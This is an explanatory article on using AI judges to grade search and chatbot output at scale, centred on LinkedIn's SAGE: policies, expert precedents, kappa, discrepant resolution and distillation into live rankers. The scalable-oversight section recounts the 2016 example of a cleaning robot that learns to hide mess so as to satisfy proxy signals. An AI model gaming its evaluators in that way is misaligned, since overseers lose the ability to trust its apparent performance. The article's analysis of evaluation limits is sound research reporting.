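# Supervising AI Systems with AI Judges: What Model-Graded Evaluation Catches at Production Volume and Where It Fails

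## What is an AI judge, and what would it mean for one to supervise a system?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another system's output against criteria written by people. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The system being graded may be a search engine, a recommender or a chatbot. The verdict may be a pass or a fail, a grade on a scale, or a choice between two outputs. Companies use AI judges because their products generate far more output than their staff can read.

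*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed trained annotators as they compared pairs of chatbot replies in short conversations, and found that each judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average, not counting idle pauses. Annotators in *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on speech models, worked at nearly the same pace, completing 60 ratings in 56.1 minutes. At one a minute, a reviewer who never paused would grade 480 outputs in an eight-hour day. If a service produced a million outputs a day, a team of twenty would grade 9,600 of them, just under 1 percent, and grading them all would take about 2,080 people working seven days a week.

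Expert review covers less. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers scored legal work written by a language model, and scoring a document against a list of criteria took a median of 4.7 minutes. At that rate, twenty lawyers would score about 2,000 documents a day, or 0.2 percent of the million. In medicine, cost can rule out expert review at high volume. Labeling by oncologists costs up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

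A 1 percent sample is still good enough to measure overall quality. If 5 percent of outputs are bad, a random sample of 9,600 will usually estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. But a sample this small is poor at revealing rare faults. A fault in one output out of 100,000 occurs ten times a day, and the team of twenty would see it about once in ten days, probably without recognizing a pattern. Sampling also can't stop a bad output from reaching a user.

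### Human review, engagement metrics and judges

Besides human review, the owner of the service has engagement metrics, such as clicks, dismissals, thumbs-up ratings and daily use, which measure what users do or say they like. The product already logs them, so collecting them costs almost nothing, and they cover every user. But they record only reactions to the output. A job seeker cannot click on a suitable vacancy that the search engine failed to show, and a user who believes a wrong answer may well give it a thumbs-up. In *SAGE*, a description of the judges behind LinkedIn's search, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) add that engagement data arrive late and favor whatever is already popular.

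An AI judge grades a system's output directly, without waiting for users to react. Its cost depends heavily on the model. Le and colleagues put the cost of grading by the cheapest crowd workers at 154 times that of their small judge, and the cost of grading by a large model at 92 times, so the large model is only about 40 percent cheaper than the workers. Most of the saving comes from distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to reproduce the large one's verdicts. Distillation lets LinkedIn produce more than ten million grades a day.

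*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) compares GPT-4 with the typical crowd workers used by Bing, Microsoft's search engine. GPT-4 cost one-twentieth as much, had ten times the throughput and was 28 percent more accurate. Microsoft's own employees were 24 percent more accurate than the crowd workers but cost eight times as much. The difference between Bing's cost ratio of 20 and LinkedIn's ratio of less than 2 is a reason to treat such ratios with caution, since they vary with the workers and model compared.

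Model judges are also sometimes more accurate than human graders. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor graded 522 summaries of support cases. A GPT-4o judge came closer to the auditor's labels than the majority vote of ordinary annotators did on almost every metric, and it worked about 15 times as fast. In both this study and Bing's, the judges matched the reference answers better than hired annotators did, but those answers still came from people, the auditor in this study and searchers with a real need in Bing's.

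### Measuring, blocking and training

The reference for a company's judge begins with a policy, a human-written document that defines what counts as good or bad output. In an example from Le and colleagues, a policy for job search must specify whether a posting that asks for up to two years' experience matches a query for entry-level work. The rubric is the part of the policy that the judge receives as grading instructions.

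A judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still miss what an experienced reader would notice, because a rubric directs attention to the qualities its writers thought of. Yang and colleagues tested this with legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Lawyers who scored the work by rubric barely recovered the intended order (a mean rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 is perfect). Lawyers who picked the better of two documents recovered it well (0.91) and took less than half the time. Language models also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. However, the better documents were also longer, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them.

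A judge with a rubric can do three jobs. The most common is measuring, in which the judge grades a sample of outputs and the owner compares the average score across weeks, user groups or versions, often to find regressions, which are changes that make a system worse. The owner can also use judge scores alongside engagement metrics in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results.

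Blocking demands more of a judge, because the verdict decides whether an output reaches the user or whether a model may serve users. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a gate that shuts out any model whose compliance scores fall below a set minimum. On 49 cases, the small models that Dussert tested as judges agreed with the annotated answers between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time. A gate that relied on the weakest of them would use verdicts that were wrong almost half the time.

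In training, the judge's verdicts serve as a score that another system learns to raise or as labels that it learns from. Bing retrained parts of its ranking system on GPT-4's labels and gained about six months' worth of relevance improvement in one step. LinkedIn uses its judges for all three jobs.

The effect of a judge's error depends on whether the judge is used for measurement, blocking or training. In measurement, a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount can still show which of two versions is better. In blocking, every false alarm withholds a good output from someone. Training is the most vulnerable to these errors, because a system that learns from a judge's scores can learn the judge's mistakes along with its standards.

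### Two meanings of "scalable"

Researchers study this kind of supervision as "scalable oversight", and they use "scalable" for two separate problems. The first is volume, when a competent person could grade any one piece of output but there is more than people can read. The second is difficulty, when people could not grade the output reliably however long they looked at it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for cases where a designer can evaluate the true objective, for example by asking a human, but can't do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designer would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but in training has to rely on simpler signals, such as whether the user seems happy at first sight or whether any dirt is visible. These signals "don't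 perfectly track what we care about", and a robot that learns from them may do well by hiding the mess. The paper suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. Today's AI judges are used in a closely similar way, with experts grading a small set of cases and a model grading the rest.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) kept to this sense, summarizing the problem as training an agent "with sparse human feedback". The meaning had changed by 2022, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, though they still cited the 2016 paper. Under the definition in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), only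 tasks that humans struggle to evaluate need scalable oversight. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

When a judge is used because there are too many outputs for people to grade, anyone with access can check it by having experts grade a sample of the same outputs and counting the disagreements. That check is missing or unreliable when the outputs are too difficult for people to grade well. LinkedIn and Bing use judges mostly to handle volume, so their results are weak evidence about supervising systems more capable than the judge. Some tasks combine both problems. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), annotators read a model's written reasoning and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. One annotator estimated that studying 100 examples properly would take at least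 12 hours, and many found that the reasoning was rarely enough to decide.

The practice of having a model grade against written principles owes much to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote roughly ten principles and had a language model choose the better of two replies to a harmful prompt, applying one principle at a time. They trained a second model on those choices and used its scores to train a chatbot, without any human labels for harmfulness. They called the aim "scaling supervision" and warned that the method further automates decisions and may obscure them. By then, Bing had begun to use model-written labels for most of its offline quality metrics, with trained assessors regrading a sample each week.

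*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, judges could favor an answer for its position or length, and they misgraded math problems they were able to solve.

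### What an agreement rate hides

An agreement rate such as 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how common failures are. Suppose an expert and an AI judge grade the same 100 outputs, and the expert marks 10 as failures.

| | Expert: failure | Expert: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the expert on 89 outputs. Its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are real failures, is 8 out of 17, or 47 percent. Someone who followed up every flag would find nothing wrong more than half the time, even though the judge flags few of the acceptable outputs, because there are nine times as many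 acceptable outputs as failures.

Now replace this judge with one that passes everything. It agrees with the expert on 90 outputs, one more than before, and catches nothing.

Cohen's kappa exposes the useless judge by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The working judge flags 17 percent of outputs and the expert 10 percent. If the two graded independently at those rates, both would flag 1.7 outputs in 100 and both would pass 74.7, for a chance agreement of 76.4 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

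κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is the score of the judge that passes everything. The Bing paper cites a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors who judged the relevance of the same documents. LinkedIn's product experts reached 0.78 on job search and 0.83 on people search, but those figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so they are not strictly comparable with the Bing figure.

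The table also shows how a judge's raw score can mislead, since this judge would report a failure rate of 17 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw scores from an imperfect judge are generally biased in this way. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 81 out of 90. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

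### The claim and the objections

To supervise a live system rather than just grade it, a judge must reveal failures that samples and engagement metrics miss, and its verdicts must be accurate enough to justify holding back a release or a single answer. The claim to be tested is that a judge can do this at production volume once experts have adjusted the judge and its policy until its verdicts match theirs. There are serious reasons to doubt this. RAND, the American research organization, finds that existing judges suffer from bias, low robustness and poor alignment with experts, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. Bavaresco (2025) concludes that models need careful validation against human judgments before being used as evaluators, which brings back some of the expense that judges were supposed to remove. The Bing paper warns that a system tuned to a judge's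 labels may fit the judge's quirks instead of improving. Even a judge that applies its policy perfectly is limited by that policy, which may leave out things that matter to users.

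## How does a written policy become a judge that can grade millions of outputs a day?

LinkedIn has published the fullest account so far of how a company builds an AI judge. Its system, SAGE (Scalable AI Governance & Evaluation), grades the results of LinkedIn's job search and people search. Le and colleagues, who built it, credit it with exposing regressions that engagement metrics missed and with increasing daily users. Their first problem was that LinkedIn's product managers had a detailed sense of what a good search result was, but it was hard to put into words, and they could reasonably disagree about particular cases.

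SAGE turns that sense into a written policy, tests the policy on a few hundred precedents, and has a large language model apply it. SAGE then trains smaller models to copy the large one. The first is a judge cheap enough to run on more than ten million results a day, and the last is fast enough to rank results while the user waits.

### The policy and the precedents

LinkedIn's policy runs to 20 or 30 pages, according to VentureBeat's *Inside LinkedIn's generative AI cookbook*, which draws on interviews with the company's staff. The policy covers only whether a result matches the meaning of the query. The judge's grade doesn't depend on members' personal tastes. It also doesn't depend on the age of a posting or the number of connections between two members, because ordinary code can compute both, so a two-month-old posting can still earn the top grade.

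The policy divides relevance into attributes, such as title, location, seniority and company, with a separate rubric for each. The judge grades every attribute that the query mentions from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (great), and weighted rules combine those grades into a final one. A match on job responsibilities counts for more than a match on company size, because job seekers are usually more flexible about size. Le and colleagues accept that this design makes the judge worse at loose matches that depend on context, but it lets anyone who disputes a final grade trace it to a particular attribute.

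The two search engines need different rubrics even for the same attribute. In job search, location has only three grades. A job inside the requested area gets a 4, a job whose location is broader than the request gets a 2 if nothing bars the seeker from taking it, and a job somewhere else gets a 0. People search uses all five grades, with a 3 for a neighboring suburb or a well-known commuter town. A search for "James Dutton, Utah" found a James Dutton who lives in Evanston, Wyoming, near the Utah border, and works for a company based in Park City, Utah. The judge gave him a 4 for name and a 3 for location, whereas a filter on his home state would have removed him.

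The precedent set is a small collection of queries and results that experts on the product team have graded under the policy. Le and colleagues put its size at a few hundred examples, and VentureBeat at a few hundred to a thousand. Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, instead began by building a dataset of more than 380,000 human-labeled examples. It later wrote its judge's prompt directly from the annotators' instructions, according to the company's *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which also describes the dataset.

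Le and colleagues chose a small set for two reasons. They expected a few experts to label more accurately than a crowd of general annotators, because experts can quickly agree on what a searcher wants. They also expected the policy to keep changing, and experts can regrade a few hundred cases within hours. If Allegro changed its definition of a relevant product, some of its 380,000 labels would be out of date, and finding them would take a lot of work.

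A small set covers some rules thinly. If 300 precedents span a dozen attributes and many kinds of query, only a handful may involve a rule about ambiguous names, too few for the team to measure how well the judge applies it. With a dataset the size of Allegro's, a team can measure the judge separately on fairly rare kinds of query.

### Grading one posting

The appendix to the SAGE paper shows how the judge evaluates results from a search for "Admin Assistant" in New York City. One result is a posting titled "Mail Handler". Its header lists the location as New York, but the description requires relocation to Florida, and the work consists of handling mail and standing for eight hours a day.

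The judge splits the query into two attributes, location and title. It gives location a 0 because the description places the job in Florida and doesn't present it as remote. The title rubric compares the work rather than the wording of the title. Identical responsibilities score a 4, and an overlap of more than 70 percent in skills scores a 3. A minimal match, where the seeker would have little interest in the job or would struggle to get it, scores a 1, and significantly different work scores a 0. The judge estimates the overlap between office administration and mail handling at 20 to 30 percent and gives title a 1. The final grade is 0.

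A program that read only the header would have given this posting a 4 for location, so the judge needs the full description. The final grade differs from the plain average of the attributes, which is 0.5, so the rules for combining them do more than average them. The grade is consistent with a rule that fails any job in the wrong place, whatever else it offers.

The title grade is less well supported, because the judge's explanation describes the two roles as "very different", which is closer to the rubric's wording for a 0 than for a 1. The choice didn't affect the result here, since the posting had already failed on location. But five-point rubrics are generally hardest to apply, for people as well as models, when the choice is between two neighboring grades.

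### Why grades and not comparisons

LinkedIn's judge grades each result separately because the company wanted the grades to determine what users see. Results graded 3 or 4 make up the main list, and the system automatically suppresses those graded 0 or 1. Many academic studies instead have the judge pick the better of two results. Le and colleagues concede that comparisons have advantages for ranking results, as Yang and colleagues found with lawyers. But a judge that only compares will name a winner even when both results are bad. Product owners can reword LinkedIn's rubrics to decide how far to favor good results over a full page.

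Some practitioners advise against such scales. Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products, recommends avoiding scores from 1 to 5 (cited in Willison, 2024). Instead, he would have a single domain expert say yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and write a critique explaining each answer. He prefers one expert to several because one person's verdicts are more consistent.

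In practice, SAGE follows this advice more closely than it appears to. Its five grades lead to roughly three outcomes (show, suppress, and an intermediate outcome for a grade of 2), and the model that finally ranks live results answers yes or no. The additional grades mostly help with diagnosis. But relying on one expert would have had a drawback for LinkedIn, because disagreement among its experts was a good way to find gaps in the policy.

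### Corrections in four directions

According to Le and colleagues, companies usually treat the policy as fixed and the experts' labels as the truth, then adjust the judge until it matches both. LinkedIn found mistakes in the policy, the labels and the judge. Unusual queries exposed gaps in the policy, and the judge's verdicts exposed errors in the labels. The company therefore set up a procedure in which people, policy, precedents and judge can each lead to a correction in another.

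Experts can correct the policy by flagging any case where they think it requires the wrong grade, as they are instructed to do. They meet regularly with the product team to debate these cases and write down the outcome. In the early job search policy, the title grade depended on whether the posting's title contained the words of the query. While grading, the experts noticed that jobs can share a title but involve different work, or involve much the same work under different titles. The grade is now based on a comparison of responsibilities, which is why the judge in the example above estimated how much the two jobs overlapped.

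Disagreement among experts can also expose a gap in the policy. LinkedIn measures agreement between its experts with Cohen's kappa, and when it stays low for one type of query, the team checks whether someone misapplied the policy or whether the policy is unclear. For seniority, the problem was the rule itself, which counted how many bands separated the query from the posting, as if every step were the same size. But for someone who searches for "senior software engineer", a job as a staff engineer (one step up in technical work) is a better match than a job managing engineers. Job seekers also treat a step down very differently from a step up, and tend to rule out jobs below their level. After LinkedIn rewrote the rule to reflect these differences, agreement among the experts improved.

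The judge's grades can lead to corrections in the precedents. When its grade differs from the expert's, someone reads its reasoning to check whether it applied the policy correctly. In people search, the judge often found evidence deep in a long profile that the human grader had overlooked, such as a past job at the company named in the query. If an expert confirms the finding, LinkedIn changes the precedent and keeps the policy as it is.

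Finally, the judge's errors can point to a fault in the policy. LinkedIn's people search policy originally required the judge to read an ambiguous query in the way most favorable to the result. "Spencer Construction", for example, could mean a company or a person named Spencer who works in construction. The judge applied this rule inconsistently and often graded too generously. LinkedIn changed the rule so that only the dominant meaning counts, and users who intend a rarer meaning are expected to refine their query.

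The revised rules for title and seniority describe more accurately what job seekers want. The revised rule for ambiguous queries may do so too, but LinkedIn adopted it partly because the judge could not apply the old one reliably. Someone looking for a builder named Spencer now has to search again. When a company can change either the judge or the policy to remove a disagreement, it can end up with a policy that is easier to grade by but no closer to what users need, and the agreement score would still rise.

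### What the rise in kappa measured

Le and colleagues report how agreement between the judge and the precedents changed over four rounds of correction in people search. The judge was OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Round | Kappa | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | o3 with the first version of the policy |
| 1 | 0.71 | Experts' labels, where the judge had exposed errors |
| 2 | 0.73 | Policy on people's names, after annotators disagreed |
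| 3 | 0.75 | Grading of industry, after the judge invented details that members had supposedly declared |
| 4 | 0.77 | Policy again, at the experts' prompting |

These figures use linear weights, so the size of a disagreement matters:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two graders' grades) / (average gap expected by chance)

Linear weights count the gap between two grades, so a 3 against a 4 counts as one and a 0 against a 4 counts as four. Squared weights use the square of that gap, which makes near misses count for even less relative to large ones. The choice matters when comparing studies. For LinkedIn's small judge on people search, the same verdicts give 0.74 with linear weights and 0.83 with squared weights.

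The largest gain, 0.04 of the total 0.10, came in the first round, when LinkedIn changed the labels it was measuring the judge against. Correcting mistaken labels is reasonable, but the team looked for errors where the judge and the expert disagreed, and such a search can only raise the score.

Suppose experts have marked 300 results as good or bad and a judge agrees on 240 of them, or 80 percent. The experts re-examine the 60 disagreements and decide that the judge was right in 15. They correct those labels, and agreement rises to 255 out of 300, or 85 percent, although the judge hasn't changed. Now suppose the judge and the experts were both wrong in 12 of the 240 cases where they agreed. Nobody rechecks those cases, so they still count in the judge's favor. The judge was actually right in 228 + 15 = 243 cases, or 81 percent. The original figure was 1 point too low, and rechecking only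 the disagreements made it 4 points too high.

Medical researchers know this problem as discrepant resolution, or discrepancy analysis. It arises when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and then retest only the patients for whom the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for assessing tests without a perfect reference, says the practice is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles it out among common inappropriate practices. For an AI judge, the remedy takes fairly little extra work. Experts can also regrade a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed, without seeing the judge's verdicts, or score the finished judge on new cases that played no part in the corrections.

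The later rounds changed the policy, which can require new grades for the precedents, so the starting figure of 0.67 and the final 0.77 probably measure agreement with somewhat different labels. The individual steps are also small for a set of this size. With 300 cases, half good and half bad, a kappa of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. The error would be somewhat different for LinkedIn's five-point grades, and using the same cases in each round makes comparisons more precise. Even so, a single step of 0.02 is weak evidence that a particular revision helped, and the direction of the whole series is more convincing.

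The procedure was still useful. LinkedIn wanted a clear standard and a judge that follows it, and it now has better versions of both. But the rise of 0.10 measures the combined improvement in the policy, the labels and the judge, so it doesn't show how much the judge alone improved.

The paper's conclusion also slightly overstates the result by describing it as "matching" the agreement among expert product owners. In the paper's own figures, the judge falls below the experts in both products.

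| Linear kappa | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Large judge with experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Small judge with experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In job search, the gap between the large judge and the experts is 0.02, so "matching" is a fair description. In people search, where the four rounds took place, the gap is 0.06. The abstract's phrase, "near human-level agreement", is more accurate.

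Even this comparison may overstate how good the judge is. The expert figure measures agreement between two people, each with their own slips and habits. The judge's figure measures its agreement with precedents that the team has discussed and corrected, which should contain fewer slips. A careful expert would probably agree with those precedents more often than with another expert. To learn whether the judge is as good as an expert, LinkedIn would have to grade an expert against the same precedents.

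### Copying the large judge

o3 is too slow and expensive to grade results by the million, so LinkedIn used distillation. It took an open-source model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained it to reproduce o3's verdicts, using the same prompt structure and the same form of answer.

To build the training examples, Le and colleagues started with queries from LinkedIn's real traffic and added the kind they hope people will learn to use, such as a plain-language request for someone who can help with a mortgage in the Bay Area. o3 then graded the results. A model trained on such data tends to give high grades to nearly everything, so the team added more examples with grades from 0 to 3 until the grades were nearly evenly represented.

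The first version of the small judge for people search learned from 157,000 examples and reached a kappa of only 0.54 with the experts. Adding low-graded examples, for a total of 230,000, raised kappa to 0.56. It also raised the F1 score for poor results, which combines precision with the share of poor results found, from 0.61 to 0.66. The largest improvement came when LinkedIn stopped using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, and retrained all the parameters instead. Kappa rose to 0.67. A better version of the large judge and a total of 312,000 examples brought kappa to just under 0.74 and the F1 score for poor results to 0.85.

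The finished judge exceeds LinkedIn's minimum of 0.7 for production use. It agrees with o3 (0.81 in people search) more than with the experts, as expected of a copy, which learns o3's mistakes along with its good verdicts. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher kappa with human precedent for the small judge, 0.77. Le and colleagues report that figure for the large judge. Their breakdown is more detailed, so their figures for the small judge, 0.72 and 0.73, are safer to use.

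The small judge's agreement is 0.04 lower, but it costs far less. At the cost ratios of 92 and 154 given earlier, ten million of its verdicts cost as much as about 109,000 from o3 or 65,000 from crowd workers. The crowd-worker cost is a minimum, because it assumes the lowest possible pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for workers with no required qualifications. LinkedIn's own experts would cost far more.

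Those ratios leave out the cost of making the copy. Having o3 grade 312,000 examples costs as much as about 29 million verdicts from the small judge, or less than three days of its work at ten million a day. Training the model and building the earlier versions added to that cost. Distillation therefore makes sense for a company that needs many millions of verdicts, but one that needs 50,000 a month would probably do better to pay for the large judge.

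### The model that ranks live results

Even the small judge is far too slow to rank results while a user waits. LinkedIn's job search must be able to score 3.15 million items a second, or ten million in about three seconds, according to *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025). LinkedIn therefore distilled the judge again, into a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

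Writing out reasons takes up much of the judge's time, so the live model is trained to grade without them. Behdin and colleagues started from an earlier judge with 7 billion parameters. They first trained the small model to produce grades with reasons, then trained it further to answer only yes or no. For the second stage, they converted each of the judge's grades into a target probability of "yes", with doubtful matches somewhere in the middle. In live use, the model generates no text. The system reads the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than "no", and ranks the results by it.

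Borisyuk and colleagues measured the live model with NDCG, a ranking score that gives most weight to the top positions and equals 1 when the order is ideal. In job search, keeping the doubt in the targets by training on probabilities raised the score from 0.76 to 0.84. LinkedIn later added a model between the judge and the live ranker. This model learns from the judge's grades and then labels data much faster, which let the team expand the job search training set from 200,000 pairs to 8 million. More data beyond that brought no improvement.

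To make LinkedIn's ranker faster still, Behdin and colleagues removed half of the neurons in one type of layer and then several of the final layers, retraining after each cut. The model shrank from 600 million parameters to as few as 330 million, and its NDCG fell by less than 0.01. The position of a cut mattered, since removing only the first layer, without retraining, lowered NDCG by 0.34. For people search, according to VentureBeat, LinkedIn reduced a model from 440 million parameters to 220 million with a loss of less than 1 percent in relevance.

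The remaining cost was mostly reading. A typical job description is about 900 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and descriptions made up more than 94 percent of the text that the ranker had to process. Leaving them out reduced ranking quality by 9 percent. Asking a language model for ordinary summaries reduced it by 2.5 percent and only halved the length. So Behdin and colleagues trained a model to write summaries for the ranker in particular, using this reward:

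reward = −KL(p_summary ‖ p_full) − w × (summary length / full length)²

The first term measures how far the ranker's yes-or-no probabilities shift when the summary replaces the full description. The second penalizes length, and w sets the balance between them. The resulting summaries are less than a tenth as long as the originals and reduce quality by about 2 percent.

Only the description in the mail handler posting showed that the job was in Florida. Dropping that detail from the summary would change the ranker's answer and lower the reward if the ranker had learned to use such details, but not otherwise. The reward therefore preserves only what the ranker uses, which may be less than the judge would have used.

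The live model also departs from the policy deliberately. LinkedIn wants results that are relevant and that people will act on, so the ranker learns from two teachers, one for relevance and one that predicts actions such as clicks and applications. VentureBeat reports that the company first spent six to nine months trying to train a single model to balance the two. Borisyuk and colleagues found that the combined ranker reaches an NDCG of 0.915 in job search, against 0.948 for the relevance teacher alone. Both scores are based on the AI judge's grades, so they measure how closely each model agrees with the judge, and errors that the models learn from the judge do not lower their scores.

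### Programs as judges

Distillation still requires running a model for every verdict. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, tried to avoid this by having a large model, Claude Opus 5.5, write the judge as a computer program. The model receives a search topic, the official grading guidelines and a few examples, and writes a program of about 70 lines that looks for words and phrases. The program can then grade any number of documents for that topic without calling a model again.

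For the query "when was the salvation army founded", the program checks whether a passage is about the Salvation Army, whether it gives some answer, whether that answer is exact, and whether the passage is mainly about the question. A fixed formula turns the results into a grade from 0 to 3. Because single programs tend to grade too high, the model writes three independently, and the final grade is the average of their grades, rounded down. One passage mentions only that the organization began to use its name in 1878. The three programs graded it 1, 0 and 1. The average, 0.67, rounds down to 0, which matches the human assessor's grade.

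Agichtein and colleagues compared the programs with trained assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, on seven collections of search results. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. On three sets of short web passages, the programs scored 0.61, 0.48 and 0.65, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge (0.56, 0.50 and 0.64). On longer documents with more complicated requirements, the programs did clearly worse than Claude, for example 0.51 against 0.68 on a COVID-19 collection.

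The programs typically miss good answers that use unexpected words. One passage explained cold bridging, the loss of heat through gaps in insulation, by telling readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge. The assessor gave it a 2, and Sonnet graded it correctly. The programs all gave it a 0 because they searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". Sonnet made the opposite mistake on a query about what a baby nurse is called. It gave a 2 to a passage saying that the first name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the programs correctly gave it a 0.

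Showing the program writer 16 human-graded passages for each topic helped considerably. On four sets of web passages, the programs then agreed with the assessors more than Sonnet did when given the same examples. But the researchers picked those 16 to cover every grade, which a company could do only if it already knew the grades. When they instead used the top three passages from a simple keyword ranking, agreement hardly changed.

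The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic to write and become cheaper than Sonnet at between 200 and 350 documents. They suit a company that grades long lists of results for a fixed set of queries. Its staff can also read the rules, which produce the same grade every time. The programs suit LinkedIn less well because its users phrase their searches freely and its ranker processes only the top 250 results for each one. A single program for all topics would avoid this problem, but the ones Agichtein and colleagues tested did much worse. LinkedIn's alternative, a distilled judge, is also much cheaper than Sonnet. If it cost 92 times less than Sonnet, as it does compared with o3, a program would have to grade roughly 18,000 to 32,000 documents for the same query before it saved money.

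## What have judges caught in search that clicks did not show?

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives tracked progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a success by those measures. Users were searching again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked more ads because the ads had become more relevant relative to the search results.

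Kohavi and colleagues expected such users to drift to competitors over time, and recommended tracking sessions per user, which measures how often people come back. That metric reacts slowly. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013), Song, Shi and Fu ran a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users of a large search engine and gave about half of them an older, worse ranking. For the first three days, those users had more sessions than the others. Their sessions then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

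Other signals changed immediately. On the first day, users with the worse ranking needed 3.66 distinct queries per session, against 3.57 for the rest. The share of their queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds also fell. The extra searching was a warning here, although it had looked like growth during the Bing bug. So engagement data can reveal a fall in quality quickly if the company picks the right metric and reads it correctly.

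### Why engagement can hide a fault

Besides arriving late, engagement data favor popular items and miss results that users were never shown. They also depend on position, because people tend to click what is near the top of the page whether or not it is relevant. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* that at Pinterest, where people search for images and ideas, a change that personalizes results can raise engagement strongly while putting irrelevant content in the top positions.

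The overall click rate can also hide faults that affect few searches. Suppose users click a result in 40 percent of searches, and a fault halves that rate for a kind of query that makes up 1 percent of traffic. The overall rate falls only to 39.8 percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Measuring the rare queries separately helps only if enough people type them. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), a study of Apple's App Store, found that model-written labels helped most on rare queries, where data on users' behavior are unreliable.

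A judge's average score would dilute the same fault just as much. But with a judge, the company can choose what to grade. It can run a rare query itself, as often as it likes, and have the judge grade the results.

### Poor match rate and good recall

LinkedIn turns its judge's grades into metrics that don't depend on users' reactions. Le and colleagues call a result a poor match if the judge grades it 0 or 1, and a good match if it gets a 3 or 4. A 2 counts as neither. They then look at the first K results, where K is roughly the number that a member will see:

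poor match rate = poor matches in the first K / min(K, N)

good recall = good matches in the first K / min(K, G)

N is the number of results scored, and G is the number of good matches among everything the search retrieved, including results too far down for the member to see.

Suppose a job search retrieves 50 postings, 8 of them good, and the first ten have these grades:

4, 3, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 4

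Three of the ten postings are poor matches, so the poor match rate is 30 percent. Five of the eight good postings are among the ten, so good recall is 62.5 percent. The other three good postings rank below the poor and middling ones in the ten.

Good recall depends on G, the number of good postings the search retrieved, as well as on the visible list. If the search had retrieved only five good postings, the same ten results would have a good recall of 100 percent, even with three poor matches among them. If it had retrieved 20, good recall would be 50 percent, because only ten fit on the list and the divisor would be 10.

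A company needs both metrics because it could lower its poor match rate just by showing fewer results. But good recall only partly accounts for results that users never see. If the first stage of the search fails to retrieve a suitable job, the judge never grades it, and the loss appears in neither metric.

### The incident at LinkedIn

LinkedIn samples its live search traffic every day, has the small judge grade the results, and tracks both metrics on dashboards. During one production incident, the poor match rate in the top ten rose 40 percent from one week to the next, while the ratio of dismissals to applications, LinkedIn's closest engagement-based measure of relevance, stayed near neutral.

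The 40 percent is a relative increase. If 10 percent of results had been poor before, the rate would have risen to 14 percent, or one more poor match in every 25 results. That is a substantial decline in quality for a search engine, though an individual member might not notice it.

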